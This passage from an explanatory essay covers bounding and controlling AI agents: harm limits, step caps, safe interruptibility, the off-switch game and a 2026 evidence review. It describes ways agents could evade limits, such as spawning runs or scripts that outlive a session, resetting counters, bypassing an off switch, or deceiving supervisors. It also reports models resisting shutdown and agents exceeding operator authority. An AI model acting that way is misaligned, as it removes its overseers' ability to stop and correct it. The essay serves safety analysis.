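That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it returns a result for every input, and the modified program returns nothing for any input except possibly zero. The modified program is therefore always unsafe, and an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right about it. Whether the original program was safe remains undecidable.

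The conclusion does hold for an agent that can turn itself into any program, because Rice's theorem then applies again to checking the new version. Developers can avoid this by allowing only changes they have proved to preserve the property, as in the third step of the halting argument, or by denying the agent write access to its own code.

### How much harm can a short run do?

If no step can do more than *h* harm, whatever happened before it, then *n* steps can do at most *n* × *h*. Suppose the invoice agent can do nothing except make one payment of up to £1,000 per step. A run of 20 steps can then lose at most £20,000, and halving the number of steps halves the maximum loss.

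A small *n* does not help if *h* is very large. If one step can delete the only copy of the company's accounts, the agent can destroy them in a run of one step as easily as in a run of 20.

The condition "whatever happened before it" is important because two actions together can do more harm than the sum of what each does alone. Deleting a backup does no immediate damage while the original exists, and deleting the original loses perhaps an hour's work if the backup is still there. A tester who tried each action separately would give both a low *h*, but an agent that did both would lose all the data. *h* therefore has to be the most harm a step can do in any situation the run could reach.

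A run can also end while something it started keeps running, like the background scripts in *Agents of Chaos*. The harm from the step that launches a script includes everything the script does later, so *h* has no limit unless something limits the script. The same applies to a step that starts another agent.

The other number, *n*, no longer limits the total harm if the agent can reset its own counter or start a new run of itself. If each run can start one more before it ends, *k* runs can do *k* × *n* × *h* harm, and nothing limits *k*, even though every run terminates.

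A defender of termination can answer these objections by proposing limits on what each action can do and keeping those limits where the agent can't change them. For example, a deletion tool might move files to a store that keeps them for 30 days and that the agent can't empty, so a mistaken deletion can be reversed. These limits are harder to set for actions whose harm depends on their meaning, such as sending an email that reveals a supplier's confidential prices.

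Melo and colleagues propose limits both outside and inside the system. The outside limit is a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. The inside limit is a penalty for running time in the system's own objective:

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*)

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, and *C*(*t*) is a cost that always increases with time and eventually exceeds every possible reward. These two conditions on *C* don't guarantee halting, though the paper presents them as sufficient. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 and *C*(*t*) = 12 − 1/*t* for *t* ≥ 1. The cost always rises and always exceeds the reward, but its total increase is less than 1. A system with a reward of 0 and a one-in-five chance of reaching 10 on its next attempt would gain on average by trying again, however often it had failed.

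The exponential version of the cost, *αe^(βt)*, avoids this flaw because the increase at each step eventually exceeds any possible reward. But it still works only if the system maximises *U* and can't alter it, whereas a counter outside the system doesn't depend on what the system maximises.

Limits on effects can also be set outside the agent. Suppose the bank refuses any payment that would take the total spent from the agent's account above £5,000. The company then can't lose more than £5,000 through that account, however many runs or sub-agents there are, and even if the agent never stops. A step cap alone wouldn't give this protection, because a single bad payment could empty the account. Termination is still useful because it limits computing costs and harms that nobody thought to cap.

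Neither limit ensures that the right suppliers get paid. If control means reliably achieving one's goals, as it does for Chin and colleagues, the manager can have a firm limit on her losses and still not control the payments.

### Can an agent learn not to avoid interruption?

An agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to get round such limits, because it can't finish its task once it is shut off. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied how to prevent agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, from learning to avoid interruption.

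In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although carrying boxes is the more important job and the person only meant to keep it dry.

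An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't have this effect in the long run. Its own choices must approach the ones that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, such as going home, instead of as part of its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the learning algorithm estimates the value of an action:

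- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the reward *r* plus the discounted value of the best next action.
- Sarsa uses *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the next action the agent actually takes.

In both formulas, *s*′ is the next situation and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that *γ* is 0.9, stepping outside earns no immediate reward, and the day ends after one job. Carrying a box is worth 1 and going home is worth 0. Q-learning values stepping outside at 0.9 because it uses the value of the best next action, carrying a box, even when an operator forces the robot home. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action instead, so its estimate averages 0.45 if the operator interrupts half the time. The robot then stays inside, because sorting is worth 0.6.

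Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They repair Sarsa with a small change, updating its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The proof requires that interruptions sometimes fail at first, because an agent that could always be interrupted might never explore enough to learn its task. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets the probability of a successful interruption at 1 − *c*/log *t* after *t* steps, with *c* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1, the button still has about a 7 per cent chance of failing each time it is pressed after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but gives the agent less opportunity to explore.

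The results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a correct reward function, endless exploration, and a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other. Language-model agents don't meet these conditions. An agent can't return to the situation before it sent an email, and the ratings and tests that developers use as rewards are often flawed. Developers also mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly. These are a type of policy search, for which Orseau and Armstrong leave the question open. The theory also doesn't cover an agent whose weights stay fixed but whose next action depends on a record of earlier interruptions in its context.

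Safe interruptibility may even make it harder to stop an agent cleanly. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to keep its work in a usable state. It might delete an invoice from the old accounting system before entering it in the new one. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions, which the agent should prepare for, may need a completely different solution.

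### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would choose to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action that has value *U* to a person. The robot tries to maximise value for the person, but it is unsure what *U* is. It has three options:

- Act at once, which yields *U*.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
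- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot estimates that a payment has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of costing 20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because she will stop a bad payment. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone.

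Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the person's decision gives the robot information about what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, regardless of *U*, the robot would have no positive reason to wait.

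The result weakens when people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, whether the payment is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 7 − 13*q*. This is better than acting at once only if *q* is below about 46 per cent. A more confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes:

| Robot's estimate that the payment is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
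|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% of the time |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

A robot that is completely certain has a reason to bypass anyone who might err. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But by the same reasoning, a robot that is wrongly certain would bypass a competent adult.

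Later work relaxed the original assumptions about human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original probability distributions typically unrealistic and solves the game for arbitrary ones, showing that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates her preferences to the robot. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough. The analysis covers a single exchange and leaves repeated ones to future work.

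The game's central assumptions don't hold for language-model agents. Developers don't give such a model an explicit objective to maximise a person's unknown utility, and nothing ensures that it estimates that utility with suitable uncertainty or chooses the option with the highest expected value. Prompting a model to be unsure of its goals may change its output, but it doesn't ensure that the theorem's conditions hold. The game also attaches no penalty to waiting. In the second row of the table, waiting for a perfect supervisor gains only 0.2, so acting at once would be better if the delay lowered the payoff by more than that.

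A harness can make the agent wait for approval, whatever the model's incentives are, by refusing every unapproved payment. The manager's judgement still matters, because if they approve everything, waiting only delays the same result.

### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

Both theories concern agents that might act to keep themselves running. In 2026, Uuk and colleagues assessed how well experiments support claims that AI systems have this property and seven others that could contribute to loss of control. They gave 25 ratings across 19 studies, since some studies tested more than one property.

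Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the evidence speculative. Mostly cautionary ratings made the property weakly plausible or implausible, depending on the direction of the findings, and mostly reasonable ratings made it highly plausible or implausible. The researchers then combined the studies of each property and tested how stricter and more lenient scoring would change the result:

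| Property | Ratings | Judgment | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training but not the intention) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
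| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed reward) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
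| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a low probability. The amount of evidence behind it can vary widely. Goal misgeneralisation and strategic deception are both judged weakly plausible, but the judgment for goal misgeneralisation rests on a single study, while the one for strategic deception rests on seven ratings that mostly point the same way. Only strategic deception remains weakly plausible under the stricter scoring.

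Some of these properties would undermine the limits discussed above. Replication would let copies run beyond the original counter, and deception could get harmful actions past a judge or supervisor. The evidence for replication is speculative because the two studies of it have conflicting results. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but the evidence for self-preservation is still weak.

The largest gap is between experiments and ordinary use. No study received a "reasonable" rating for whether its findings would hold elsewhere. For the most dangerous properties, this may be impossible to fix because a fully realistic test could be unsafe. The researchers also favoured influential studies, so their sample probably overrepresents striking positive results. They had no model of how the properties work together, so they couldn't estimate the overall chance of losing control.

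The assessment's search for studies ended in August 2025, so it omits later models and incidents, including those in 2026 in which agents exceeded the authority their operators had given them and affected real systems. It also leaves out passive loss of control, such as when a manager approves payments without reading them.
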